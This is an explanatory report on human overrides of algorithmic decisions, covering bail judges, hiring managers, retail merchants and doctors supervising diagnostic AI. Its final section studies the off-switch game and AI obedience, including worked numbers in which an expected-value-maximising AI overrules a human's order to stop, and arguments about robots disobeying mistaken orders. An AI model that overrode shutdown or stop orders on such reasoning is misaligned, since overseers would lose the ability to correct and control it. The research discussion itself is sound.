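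Monash Business School's summary of the study, *AI blind spot*, describes the teachers as less likely to correct a harsh grade from an AI. The study measured how far the final grade was from the fair one, so the teachers may have corrected grades just as often, but by less. Either way, a student who deserved an 8 but was first given a 5 was worse off if the teacher thought the 5 came from an AI.

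In the same summary, Megalokonomou attributes this to people taking strictness as a sign of competence. The evidence for this is fairly weak. Teachers rated the AI's ability below the colleague's whether the grade was harsh or lenient, although the difference was smaller for harsh grades. They also gave these ratings after choosing their own grade, so they may partly have been justifying that choice. The effect seemed largest among teachers who were younger, had postgraduate degrees or were comfortable with technology, but the differences between groups are uncertain.

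Agreement with a machine can be much higher in real work. RisCanvi predicts whether prisoners in Catalonia will reoffend. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (2024) cites a finding that its users agree with it 96.8% of the time, even though just 18% of the prisoners it marks as likely to reoffend do so (its positive predictive value).

The officials may be accepting these false alarms on purpose, because they would rather hold a harmless prisoner than release a dangerous one. But the procedure also favours agreement. They see the system's assessment first and then press one button to confirm it or another to modify it, so they never have to form their own judgment.

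People may not notice that a system is misleading them. In an experiment from *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition* (2026), participants who accepted a biased AI's advice more readily made more mistakes and tended to find the advice more helpful. If an organisation judges a tool by how much its reviewers like it, the most favourable ratings could therefore come from the reviewers the tool misleads most.

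### Sixty-two bail judges

Professionals with real cases have more information than participants in an experiment. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied 62 bail judges who handled 37,855 cases in a large American city between 2016 and 2020. For each defendant, the judge saw a recommendation and two risk scores like the PSA's, one for missing a hearing and one for a new arrest. The tool recommended detention only for defendants with the highest new-arrest score, about 16% of cases.

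The judges released 54% of the people whom the tool would have detained, and detained 12% of those whom it would have released. By law, they could consider only the risk that a defendant would miss court or be arrested again, either of which the researchers call misconduct. The researchers can therefore judge the overrides by a single standard, which they couldn't do with sentencing, for example.

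Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate. If a judge released 85% of defendants, the alternative was to release the 85% with the lowest scores. Directly comparing misconduct rates among the defendants each judge released would be unfair, because a strict judge who releases only the safest defendants will see little misconduct. Under the matched comparison, a judge who ranks defendants in the same order as the algorithm will tie with it, even if the judge is stricter than the tool's designers, and can do better or worse only by ranking them differently.

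The comparison still requires an estimate of how the lowest-scoring 85% would have behaved if released, including those the judges kept in jail. The court's rota made this possible because it assigned defendants arrested at the same time and place to judges more or less by chance, so each judge faced a similar mix of people.

Among defendants below a certain score, one judge might release 80%, another 90% and another 98%. Court records show how much misconduct there was among the defendants each judge released. The researchers drew a line through these points and extended it to 100% to estimate the misconduct rate if everyone below that score had been released, which is what the algorithm would do with that score as its cut-off. They repeated this for many cut-offs, until they had an estimated misconduct rate for every judge's release rate.

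Without this step, the records would have been almost useless for estimating what share of judges did worse than the algorithm. That share could be anything from 0% to 98%, depending on whether one assumes that all or none of the detained defendants would have reoffended if released.

Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better. On average, the judges' discretion raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. Of the people the judges released, 15.9% committed misconduct, compared with an estimated 14.7% if everybody had been released. Releasing everybody would still have led to more incidents in total, because more people would have been free.

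The researchers also estimate that 69% of the judges would have done better by choosing at random whom to release. That figure has attracted the most attention but is the least certain, with a 95% confidence interval from about 42% to 97%. The 90% figure is more certain, because the result was still at least 87% when the researchers extended the lines only as far as the most lenient judge and then made the best or worst assumption about everyone else.

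Two goals that judges might have had, and that the misconduct rate doesn't measure, don't explain why some judges were less accurate than the algorithm. Counting only violent arrests gave similar results, so the explanation isn't that judges worried about violence and cared little about missed hearings. The weaker judges also weren't accepting more misconduct in return for treating racial groups more equally. About a third of judges had smaller racial gaps in release than the algorithm, among defendants who were equally likely to commit misconduct, but the judges who beat the algorithm on accuracy also tended to have the smaller gaps.

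Some of the apparent overrides may have been mistakes about how much defendants could pay. The study counts people who couldn't pay their bail as detained, so a judge who set bail at an amount he wrongly thought the defendant could afford appears in the data as having chosen detention.

### What the better judges did differently

Better judges overrode the algorithm about as often as weaker ones. The researchers compared judges who were at least 90% likely to be worse than the algorithm with all the others, whom they call high-skill. The high-skill group can therefore include some judges who were probably worse than the algorithm too. As a group, though, high-skill judges had 1.5 percentage points less misconduct than the algorithm would have had, while the weaker judges had 3.5 points more.

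The high-skill and weaker judges also used the facts behind the score in almost the same way. Angelova and colleagues showed this by training a model to imitate each group using only those facts. The two models had nearly identical misconduct rates, both slightly worse than the algorithm's. The high-skill judges did better than the model of them, and the weaker judges did worse than theirs. So the difference between the groups probably came from information outside the score.

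For the weaker judges, that information seems to have been mostly noise. The imitation accounts for only 0.7 of their 3.5 points of extra misconduct, or 1.0 if it can also use the other facts in the report the judges read. The remaining 2.5 points come from decisions that followed no pattern the researchers could find.

Less skilled judges were more reluctant than highly skilled ones to release people who had no phone number or lived in another state, although neither fact helped much to predict misconduct. They were also more willing to release people whose report listed an aggravating factor, such as a threat to others, even though such factors did predict misconduct.

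The weaker judges also set money bail more often, by 9.9 percentage points, while the high-skill judges more often ordered supervision or conditions related to drugs and alcohol. Treatment or supervision may itself prevent misconduct, so some of the high-skill judges' advantage may come from the conditions they set rather than from choosing the right people to release.

The clearest example of noise is how judges react after hearing the case of someone arrested for murder or another serious violent crime while on pretrial release. A different judge had usually released that person, and the case has no bearing on the next defendant. Over the next four shifts, however, judges' release rates were 5.4 percentage points lower on average, mainly because they detained more people whom the algorithm rated low-risk. The rates were back to normal by the fourth shift.

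The extra detentions had no detectable effect on the misconduct rate among the people still released. Release rates for non-white defendants fell by 10 points, while those for white defendants barely changed. Only the less skilled judges reacted, and the high-skill judges' release rates stayed about the same.

Twenty-eight of the judges also answered a survey about what mattered to them when they set money bail. The high-skill judges gave more weight to mental health, drug problems and the defendant's finances, while the less skilled judges gave more weight to demographic facts such as race. The sample is small, but the answers fit the court records.

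Judges' CVs were a poor guide to their skill. Years of experience and a law degree made no detectable difference, although former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the high-skill group. Past performance was more useful, since a judge's results in the first half of the period predicted those in the second half fairly well, with a correlation of 0.64. This matters for any proposal to limit who may override.

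### A trial in which the judge did better

In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025) used a trial that randomised whether a judge saw the PSA score in each bail case. Seeing the score didn't make the judge's decisions about cash bail more accurate. But replacing the judge with the algorithm's recommendations or a large language model would have made the decisions less accurate.

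This is strong evidence against assuming that an algorithm is better than a judge, but it contradicts the study of the 62 judges less directly than it seems to. Angelova and colleagues used the algorithm to rank defendants but kept each judge's own release rate. Ben-Michael and colleagues tested the algorithm's recommendations unchanged, including its threshold for recommending cash bail. A score can rank people well and still lead to bad decisions if its designers set that threshold too high or too low.

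The judges may also have had different information. In the city Angelova and colleagues studied, judges usually decided from the written report before the hearing. The hearing generally took less than five minutes, and the prosecutor was almost never there. A judge who hears proper arguments from both sides is more likely to learn something that the score leaves out.

### Exceptions in hiring and retail

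Hiring managers are more likely to have private information than those bail judges were, because they interview the applicants. In *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2017) studied 15 firms filling low-skilled service jobs, similar to data entry or call-centre work. An online test rated each applicant green, yellow or red, from best to worst. Firms encouraged their managers to use the ratings but let them hire whomever they preferred.

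The ratings predicted how long workers stayed. Among people who had left by the end of the study, greens had stayed 12 days longer than yellows, who had stayed 18 days longer than reds. These differences mattered to the firms because the median worker left after only 99 days and spent the first few weeks in paid training. Managers may also have picked unusually good yellows and reds. If so, the differences among ordinary applicants would be even larger than these figures suggest.

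For the same reason, comparing the yellow applicants who were hired with the green ones can't show whether overrides help. Hoffman and colleagues compared managers with one another. They counted an exception when a manager hired a yellow applicant while a green one went unhired, or a red applicant while a yellow or green one did. If managers made exceptions only when they knew something good about an applicant, the managers who made the most exceptions should have ended up with the best workers.

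Managers who made more exceptions hired people who left sooner, even after the researchers allowed for the test scores of each manager's applicants. The data covered 445 managers and about 91,000 people hired after the test was introduced. Where firms recorded output per hour, exceptions were not linked to higher productivity, so the managers did not appear to be trading longer service for faster work.

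This evidence is weaker because the researchers couldn't see job offers. If every green applicant turns a manager down and she then hires a yellow one, the hire counts as an exception in the data even though she followed the test. An unpleasant workplace might have both more refusals and more people leaving early, which would look like bad judgment by its manager. The researchers tried to limit this problem in their analysis, but a manager's exceptions are still a less exact measure than a judge's overrides. The result also concerns managers' averages, so many individual exceptions may have been good.

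Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020), in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power to Override Data-Driven Decision-Making Tools*, worked with a retailer whose merchants could overrule a data-driven tool's recommendations. The overrides reduced profitability by 5.77% overall, but their effect depended on the product. They raised profitability for products whose sales were still growing and lowered it for mature and declining ones.

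Private information is a plausible explanation for the difference. A new product has little sales history, so a merchant who has talked to customers or suppliers may know about demand that the data doesn't show yet. When a product has sold steadily for ten years, the sales record contains most of what the merchant knows about demand.

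## Doctors supervising diagnostic AI

Some people have concluded from results like these that doctors should stop correcting diagnostic AI once it is good enough. In *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, an August 2026 opinion piece in the medical journal JAMA, Ezekiel Emanuel, Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla argue that when AI alone is consistently better than doctors alone, a doctor who steps in to correct its errors will probably make care worse.

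Epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026) summarizes an essay arguing that large language models already match or outperform doctors at five tasks: taking a history, listing the possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing treatment that follows guidelines, and managing chronic disease. The essay predicts that the gap will grow, because AI is improving quickly and doctors who rely on it may lose skill. As evidence that supervision then does harm, it cites the 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, in which human-AI pairs did worse on average than the AI alone when the AI was better than the human. It also predicts that AI will be ready to do some of this work without a doctor by 2030. According to the synopsis, the essay accepts that radiology still works best with both, because AI alone hasn't reliably beaten doctors there.

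Emanuel told Southwick (2026), in the interview *Ezekiel Emanuel*, that if an AI is right 99.9% of the time, doctors who correct it are more likely to introduce an error than to find one. The break-even rate worked out earlier does fall towards zero as an AI improves, but the diagnostic systems in the studies below are far less accurate than that.

The meta-analysis also gives an average, so a doctor who overrides a strong AI rarely and well can still improve on the AI's performance. The essay's other main review, which covers 52 clinical studies, found that teams of doctors and AI did no better than the AI alone, according to Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026). This finding doesn't show that the doctors made the AI worse.

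Two of the authors could profit if the prediction comes true. Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, an online primary-care company that uses AI, and his father, Vinod Khosla, has invested in Curai and in OpenAI. The Medical Republic's *JAMA editors hallucinating, not AI* also reports that Emanuel is a venture partner at Oak HC/FT, an investment firm with healthcare holdings. Prasad, in *JAMA essay argues that AI will be better than docs*, finds the central claim plausible but replies that most essays in JAMA come from people who profit from what they recommend. These interests are a good reason to check the evidence, but they don't determine whether the claim is true. Doctors still supervise the AI at Curai, as Vinod Khosla acknowledges in Khosla Ventures' *Medicine Needs to Get Serious About AI*.

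### Two trials with the same six cases

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial that seems to show what the essay describes. In late 2023, 50 American doctors had an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients. For each case, they listed three possible diagnoses with the evidence for and against each, chose the most likely one and proposed up to three next steps. Graders awarded points for every part without knowing who had written the answer, so a score of 76% means 76% of the available points, not 76% of diagnoses correct.

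Half the doctors could use GPT-4 in addition to their normal reference works. Their median score was 76%, against 74% for the others, a difference that chance could easily explain. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

The doctors may have received worse advice from GPT-4 than the researchers did, so they didn't necessarily ignore good advice. The researchers had written and refined the prompt that produced the 92%, while the doctors wrote their own, and more than a third of those with GPT-4 had used it at most once before. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, points out that the trial didn't test any of the explanations for the gap, which include poor prompts and doctors' attachment to their first impressions. Goh and colleagues warned against reading the result as support for AI without doctors, because people had already selected and summarised the facts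 of each case.

Several of the same researchers then tried to close the gap in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026), which reused the cases and scoring but gave GPT-4 long instructions for working with a doctor. After the doctor and the AI had each analysed the case, the system could display a table listing every diagnosis, who had proposed it and a short critique. The doctor could then question the AI before giving a final answer.

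| | Goh and colleagues | Everett and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 50, in late 2023 | 70, in the winter of 2024–25 |
| Model | GPT-4 in ordinary ChatGPT | GPT-4 with custom instructions |
| How the AI got the case | Doctors wrote their own prompts | Doctors pasted in the whole case |
| Who judged first | No set order | The AI in one group, the doctor in the other |
| Were disagreements shown? | Only if the doctor asked | Yes, in a table with critiques |
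| Score without AI | 74% | 75% |
| Score with AI | 76% | 85% (AI first), 82% (doctor first) |
| AI alone | 92% | 87% |

The left-hand scores are medians and the right-hand scores are averages. The median for the AI alone in the second trial was 89.5%, rounded to 90% in the abstract.

Neither group in the second trial differed significantly from the AI alone. That doesn't prove the groups performed as well as the AI, since the AI's score comes from only 30 answers and its average was still the highest. But the doctors' involvement lowered scores far less than in the first trial, if at all. So letting a doctor have the final word doesn't necessarily cause a large loss in performance.

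Everett and colleagues credit their custom design, because the AI's own score had barely changed. The trial can't show which part of the design helped. Both groups had access to the table of disagreements, so there was no comparison with doctors who lacked it, and pasting in the whole case may account for much of the improvement. The doctors also had more experience with AI than those in the first trial. The 75% score comes from the first answers of the doctors who judged before the AI, so some of their rise to 82% could have come from taking a second look.

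Another trial suggests that doctors using an AI can match its performance even without a special display. In *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, 92 doctors decided what to do next in five cases. Such decisions include whether to biopsy a lung mass now or watch it first. Half of the doctors could use GPT-4 through ordinary ChatGPT. Cohen reports in *Chatbots outperform doctors in diagnosing many diseases, study finds* that the chatbot alone did better than the doctors without one, but the doctors who used it matched its performance.

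These GPT-4 trials produced one clear loss and two near ties. They support neither the essay's general rule nor the old belief in medical informatics that a person and a computer together will outperform either alone. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026), a commentary from BMJ Digital Health & AI, makes the point about this belief and calls for studies in working clinics.

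### Who should judge first

In the trial by Everett and colleagues, overall scores did not clearly differ between doctors who saw the AI's answer first and those who made their own judgment first. But on the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient, doctors who saw the AI's answer first scored about nine points higher. The interval around that estimate runs from 1 to 16 points, so the real advantage could be small.

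This is probably because people defer more to an answer they see before forming their own. Researchers quoted in Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* found this among physicians as well as laypeople. Deferring helps when the AI scores 87% and the doctor 75%. The radiologists in the earlier knee-scan study had judged first, and they mostly kept their own answers even when the AI was right. With a less accurate AI, keeping their own answers would have protected their patients.

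Letting the doctor go first created a different problem in the trial. The doctors pasted their answers into the system along with the case, and the AI tended to repeat them despite instructions to disregard the doctor's view. In a sample of 58 cases, all three of the doctor's diagnoses appeared in the AI's list in 48% of cases when the doctor had gone first, but only 3% when the AI had. A doctor who sees her own diagnosis in the AI's list may take it as confirmation when the AI is mostly repeating her.

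It might work better if the doctor recorded an answer, the AI assessed the case without seeing that answer, and the system then compared the two. The trial didn't test this arrangement, and doctors could still abandon a good answer after seeing the AI's. Among the doctors who judged first, scores for the diagnosis and next steps rose in 36% of cases after they saw the AI's view and fell in 8%.

### When the advice is wrong

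Doctors may also accept an AI's mistakes. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial in which 44 doctors could consult recommendations from OpenAI's GPT-4o on six invented cases. The researchers inserted serious errors into some of the recommendations for one group and gave the other group error-free ones.

Doctors with the error-free advice scored 84.9% on average and those with the flawed advice 73.3%, a difference of 14 points after statistical adjustment. Their leading diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with the error-free advice and 76.1% with the flawed advice. About 70% of the doctors consulted the recommendations. The flawed advice lowered scores even though, according to NEJM Clinician, all the doctors had completed a 20-hour course on AI.

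The 14 points are the difference between doctors' results with good advice and their results with bad advice. The trial had no group without AI, so part of that gap may come from good advice helping rather than bad advice hurting. The result still undermines the idea that a doctor's signature guarantees the doctor has caught the AI's errors. But it is a weak argument for removing the doctor, because an AI working alone would have passed on every error the researchers inserted.

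Warnings can help doctors who use diagnostic AI. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 doctors with AI training six cases and optional recommendations from a newer model, ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors. Half the doctors also saw two cues. One gave ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test, and the other rated each recommendation with a number and a traffic light, based on the average judgment of three language models from different families. These doctors scored 7.6 points higher than the others, with an interval from 1.4 to 13.9.

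The trial is reported in a preprint. Half of the AI's recommendations in it were wrong, so the doctors had good reason to be suspicious. If an AI is right nine times in ten, a warning that makes doctors doubt every recommendation a little more could easily lower accuracy. The traffic light is more promising than a general warning because it points to particular answers, but the trial tested the two together. A light based on other language models will also stay green when they make the same mistake as the first one.

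### Loss of skill

A doctor can catch an AI's mistakes only while she can still make the diagnosis herself. Medical Economics notes that researchers have documented a loss of skill among endoscopists, who examine the bowel with a camera, after exposure to AI-assisted colonoscopy. That finding doesn't show how quickly doctors would lose the ability to reason from a patient's history, and hour-long trials can't show it either.

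If supervising doctors lose diagnostic skill, they will gradually catch fewer of the AI's errors, and a hospital may not notice while the AI is usually right. This gives Emanuel and his co-authors a reason to doubt that supervision will work as well in ten years as it does now. But doctors who never make a diagnosis would presumably lose skill even faster than those who check an AI's. Emanuel told Southwick that hospitals will still need doctors who can manage without AI during a power cut or a cyberattack.

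Those doctors will need practice, and some of it will have to come from judging cases before they see the AI's answer. The results on order suggest this may lower accuracy a little now, but it will keep the doctors able to find mistakes later.

### Written cases and real patients

The most direct reply to the essay is that its evidence comes mostly from simulations. Southwick reports that Eric Topol, a cardiologist, said the superiority of AI "remains unproven" for this reason. John Whyte, who heads the American Medical Association (AMA), made a similar criticism, according to TecnoAndroid's *IA autonoma in medicina*. The essay claims that supervision holds back a superior AI, which can hardly be true if the AI isn't superior with actual patients.

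AI's results in simulated diagnosis are impressive, but some of the comparisons with doctors are uneven. Medical Economics lists several results that the essay cites. OpenAI's o3 model put the right diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, compared with 15.9% for 20 doctors who worked on 302 of them. A Microsoft system was right about four times as often as doctors on 56 difficult cases, but those doctors could not consult colleagues, textbooks or the internet.

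Robert Wachter, who leads the department of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, accepts that AI will often beat doctors when given a curated set of facts. But he objects that patients usually don't know which facts matter. He cites an Oxford study in which AI did much worse at diagnosis when laypeople described a case to it than when it received the written case.

Emanuel and Baker-Butler answer him in *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited* (Wachter, 2026). They object that the laypeople were passing on somebody else's symptoms, so "the worst headache of their life" could turn into a "bad headache". The criticism is fair, but real patients also leave things out, so the AI has to ask the right questions. Emanuel and Baker-Butler cite AMIE, a Google system that interviews patients by text. Expert doctors judged that it drew out the main complaint well in 97% of simulated consultations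 with actors, compared with 50% for human doctors.

They also describe a study of 461 real visits. An AI questioned each patient online and recommended treatment, then a doctor with access to those recommendations made their own. They report that the doctors' recommendations were worse than the AI's. This is their best evidence, because the facts came from real patients and the doctors could have copied the AI. But the doctors may not have read the AI's recommendations, and the study compared the quality of the recommendations, not whether the patients recovered.

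A later study of AMIE in a real clinic was less favourable to AI alone. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), 100 patients at a Boston primary-care practice chatted with AMIE up to five days before an urgent appointment. AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the final diagnosis in 90% of cases, and its first three suggestions did in 75%.

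Clinicians then rated AMIE's diagnoses and treatment plans against the doctors' without knowing which were which. They found no significant difference in the quality of the diagnoses or in how safe and appropriate the plans were, but they rated the doctors' plans as more practical and better value. The clinic had sent the doctors AMIE's transcript and diagnoses before the appointments, so this was close to a comparison between AI alone and doctors with AI. The doctors' involvement made the plans more practical and better value without making them detectably less safe or appropriate.

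The study can't show that AMIE would be safe alone. A doctor watched every chat and corrected AMIE's errors with the patient afterwards. None of the chats met the criteria for stopping, but with only 100 patients, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%. The clinic also excluded emergencies, pregnant patients and mental health complaints. Doctors who had received AMIE's list contributed to the medical records that supplied the final diagnoses, which may have raised its score.

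Randomised trials provide evidence for some narrow tasks. In a 2023 trial that Medical Economics describes, people with type 2 diabetes who adjusted their insulin with a voice-based AI reached the right dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 under standard care. This supports the claim that AI can adjust insulin better than standard care does, but it doesn't show that a doctor who checked the AI's doses would have made them worse.

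Scan reading seems like another natural place to try AI alone, since the doctor and the AI can look at the same image, but the essay doesn't claim that AI is already better at this. The knee-scan study in which radiologists lowered accuracy used a simulated AI, so it isn't evidence that a real system could safely read scans without them.

Even a large advantage in diagnosis might not make patients healthier. *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD* describes a randomised trial in Kenyan primary-care clinics, where a language model that advised clinicians improved their records of diagnoses and treatment plans but did not reduce treatment failure. The clinicians stayed in charge, so the trial doesn't test AI alone, but it does show why a higher score for reasoning may not help the patient, with or without a supervising doctor. To test whether supervision improves patients' health, researchers would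 have to randomly assign patients to AI alone or to AI with a supervising doctor, and compare the outcomes.

### Comfort, judgment and blame

Other replies concern the role of doctors. In Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*, Whyte asked whether anyone with chest pain would really want a language model to treat them in an emergency room. A framework from the AMA and the Digital Medicine Society lists human connection, clinical judgment and responsible use of technology among a doctor's lasting duties. Patients may care deeply about these, but a doctor who provides comfort can still change a correct diagnosis to a wrong one.

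Wachter compares doctors to doormen, who kept their jobs after automatic doors arrived because they also took in parcels and listened to complaints. Emanuel and Baker-Butler reply that keeping a doorman doesn't kill anyone. Their reply is strong if supervision causes deadly errors, but it doesn't separate the doctor's presence from the doctor's power to override the AI. A hospital could have a doctor explain the diagnosis and discuss what the patient wants without encouraging that doctor to change it. These roles are harder to separate when deciding whether a frail patient should have an operation, because the right treatment depends partly on what the patient values.

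Responsibility is also separate from accuracy, but a hospital can't remove the supervising doctor without deciding who is responsible for the AI's mistakes. In Health Populi's *Dr. Wachter Bets on A Giant Leap for AI in Health Care* (2026), Wachter recalls the legal scholar Michelle Mello asking whether it is fair that a doctor gets sued for trusting an AI that was right the last 20 times and then went badly wrong. That doctor is in much the same position as the lender's reviewer described earlier, who takes the blame without a realistic chance to prevent the mistake.

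Removing the doctor would end that unfairness but leave the patient with nobody obvious to hold responsible. Emanuel concedes that liability, regulation and payment are unresolved. With Wachter and Alon Bergman, he has proposed that regulators license autonomous medical AI somewhat as they license doctors, according to Axios' *Future of Health Care*. A licence could set the standard an AI must meet before it treats anyone, but someone would still have to compensate the patients it harms.

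## When an AI should defer to a person who makes mistakes

In the cases so far, a person looked at the AI's answer and chose whether to change it. An AI system that can act by itself, such as a program that deletes files or books travel, can either act without asking or defer, which means letting a person decide whether the action goes ahead. If that person always judged correctly, deferring would be safe, though it would cause some delay. But people sometimes stop good actions and approve bad ones, so even an AI that aims only to help them may help them more by not asking. The same reasoning could also lead it to ignore an order to stop.

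### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, turned this choice into a simple model with one human and one robot, which stands for any AI system. The robot has an action in mind that is worth *U* to the human. *U* is positive if the action helps her and negative if it harms her. She knows *U* but can't write her preferences down fully, so the robot has only a range of possible values and their probabilities. It moves first and has three options:

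- It can act at once, which yields *U*.
- It can switch itself off, which yields 0.
- It can propose the action and wait. The human then allows it, which yields *U*, or switches the robot off, which yields 0.

The robot's only goal is to maximise value for the human. If it doesn't ask her, it should act when the action's average value, E[*U*], is positive and switch itself off when it is negative, which is worth max(E[*U*], 0). A perfectly rational human would allow the action whenever its actual value, *U*, is positive and stop it whenever it is negative, so deferring to her is worth E[max(*U*, 0)].

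For a robot, deferring to a person who never makes mistakes is worth at least as much as deciding alone, because she can allow the action when it is good and stop it when it is bad, while the robot has to make one choice for all cases. Deferring is worth more if the action might be either good or bad. This is true even if the robot is 99% sure the action is good, since she will stop it only in the 1% of cases where it is bad.

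A lightning strike would also shut the robot down, but lightning is as likely to interrupt a good action as a bad one. The robot therefore has a reason to protect itself from lightning but not from a rational human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that a robot's incentive to accept correction comes from its uncertainty about what the human wants and the human's ability to choose well.

### Adding human error

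Now suppose the human sometimes chooses wrongly, and let *p*(*U*) be the chance that she approves an action worth *U*. The gain from deferring, compared with the best the robot can do alone, is

E[*p*(*U*)*U*] − max(E[*U*], 0)

The value of deferring to a person can be negative. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool with no adult on board. The car has little uncertainty about what it should do, and the toddler would not know when to press an off switch.

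An example with invented numbers shows when an AI should defer. An action is worth +10 with probability 0.9 and −20 with probability 0.1. In a second version, the −20 becomes −200.

| What the robot does | Average value if the harm is 20 | Average value if the harm is 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Acts at once | 7 | −11 |
| Switches itself off | 0 | 0 |
| Asks a perfect human | 9 | 9 |
| Asks a human who is wrong 20% of the time | 6.8 | 3.2 |

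When the harm is 20, the fallible human approves 80% of the good actions, which adds 7.2, and lets through 20% of the bad ones, which subtracts 0.4. The total of 6.8 is slightly less than the 7 from acting at once. If her error rate is *e*, asking yields 9 − 11*e*, so it beats acting at once only if she is wrong less than about 18% of the time.

When the harm is 200, acting at once is worse than doing nothing, and asking the same human now adds 3.2 to what the robot could achieve alone. She is still right in 80% of cases, whereas a robot that always acted would be right in 90%. So an AI can be more accurate than its supervisor and still do better by asking her, because she blocks most of the rare actions that would do enormous damage.

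If the person errs 20% of the time, asking her is better than acting without asking once the harm exceeds 22.5, but it is better than doing nothing only while the harm is below 360. Above that, the expected harm from the 2% of cases in which she approves a harmful action exceeds the expected benefit of the good actions she approves, so the robot should switch itself off without asking. Human approval is therefore a poor safeguard against harm so extreme that a 2% chance of wrongly approving it is too high.

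*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) shows that the robot's best choice depends on only five numbers: the chance that the action is good, the average gain if it is, the average harm if it isn't, and how often the human judges correctly in each case. The robot does better to ask than to act when the human would, on average, prevent more harm than the benefit she would block. This is the report's earlier condition for a worthwhile reviewer, with mistakes weighted by severity. In the first version of the example, she prevents 0.1 × 0.8 × 20 = 1.6 of harm and blocks 0.9 × 0.2 × 10 = 1.8 of benefit, so acting is better than asking. In the second version, she prevents 16 and still blocks 1.8, so asking is better.

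The two kinds of human error are worth separating because people may not make them equally often. In the original model's formula, mistakes become rarer as the stakes rise, so a human who wrongly stops 20% of the +10 actions would approve only about 6% of the −20 actions and almost none of the −200 ones. Asking her would be worth about 7.1 in the first version, slightly more than acting.

People choosing between two nearly identical hotels may behave like this, but reviewers often don't, because they can't see which cases have high stakes. In the maths experiment described earlier, people changed the worst estimates no more often than the others. An AI that assumed they would catch its biggest mistakes would have asked them too often and trusted their approval too much.

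### An order to stop as evidence

In the off-switch game, the human's decision is final. If the robot could choose what to do after hearing her decision, it would sometimes go ahead against her order. Suppose the action has a 10% chance of being harmful and the human is wrong 20% of the time. Given her order to stop, the chance of harm rises to about 31%. If the harm is 20, the action is still worth about +0.8 on average, so a robot that maximises expected value would overrule her. If the harm is 200, the average falls to about −55 and the robot would stop.

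Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, questions the claim that capable AI systems would be hard to shut down before they caused a catastrophe. He argues that a request to shut down is a credible sign that carrying on may end very badly, so many systems that place some value on human welfare would comply. He compares them to his dog, who prefers to eat something disgusting he has found on a walk but prefers to drop it once told to. An AI could similarly have good reason to keep running until somebody objects, and then a strong reason to stop.

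The numbers above support him, provided that the AI already treats a catastrophe as possible and the human's objections as informative. If it has put the chance of serious harm at zero, no objection will raise it. Thorstad replies that anyone who expects AI systems to be so badly confused, or so indifferent to what people want, has to defend that assumption. He is right that the earlier theorems don't establish that assumption. But an organisation installs an off switch partly for the case in which the AI is badly confused, and it needs the switch to work then, however unlikely that case is.

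### Obeying orders or inferring preferences

A robot that treats orders as evidence can also learn from many of them at once. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) compares two robots whose owner gives an order in each round. She knows what she wants but sometimes gives the wrong order. One robot always obeys, while the other uses all her orders so far to estimate what she cares about and takes the action that best fits the estimate.

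Suppose a woman orders decaf every evening for a month and then taps the button for espresso. A coffee machine that always follows orders makes the espresso, which keeps her awake. A machine that infers her preferences might make decaf again, because a slip is more likely than a sudden change of taste. But she may want espresso because she has a deadline that night, which her past orders wouldn't show.

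Milli and colleagues proved that if the robot's model of its owner is right, the robot that best infers her preferences from her orders never does worse on average than the obedient one. It does better unless she is perfectly rational, because single mistakes matter less once the robot has seen many orders. An owner who makes more mistakes eventually gains more, but the gain takes longer because her orders are less informative. The robot also becomes less obedient, and after enough rounds it follows her order only when that order is the best available action.

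The result reverses if the robot's model leaves out something the owner cares about. In simulations with ten possible actions and ten features that could matter to the owner, robots whose models lacked some of the features disobeyed more than they should have, and could do worse than a robot that always followed orders. Robots whose models included irrelevant features obeyed more than they needed to, but still did better than one that always followed orders.

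For example, suppose a shopping assistant takes account of price and delivery time but has no way to represent allergies. Its owner, who can't eat nuts, keeps ordering an expensive nut-free loaf. The assistant can't explain this choice, so it treats the orders as mistakes and buys a cheaper loaf that contains nuts. An assistant that also tracked the colour of the packaging might wrongly conclude that she likes blue wrappers, but it would buy the right bread. With more orders, it could learn that the colour doesn't matter. More orders wouldn't teach the first assistant about her allergy, because it has no way to represent one.

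Milli and colleagues advise designers to err towards obedience for now, mainly because they consider it almost certain that a robot's model of complicated human preferences will be wrong somewhere. A model with gaps tends to make the robot too sure that the human is mistaken. They don't recommend blind obedience as a permanent rule, however. For example, a self-driving car should let its owner take over when it is going too fast in the snow, but it shouldn't let a child switch it to manual by accident.

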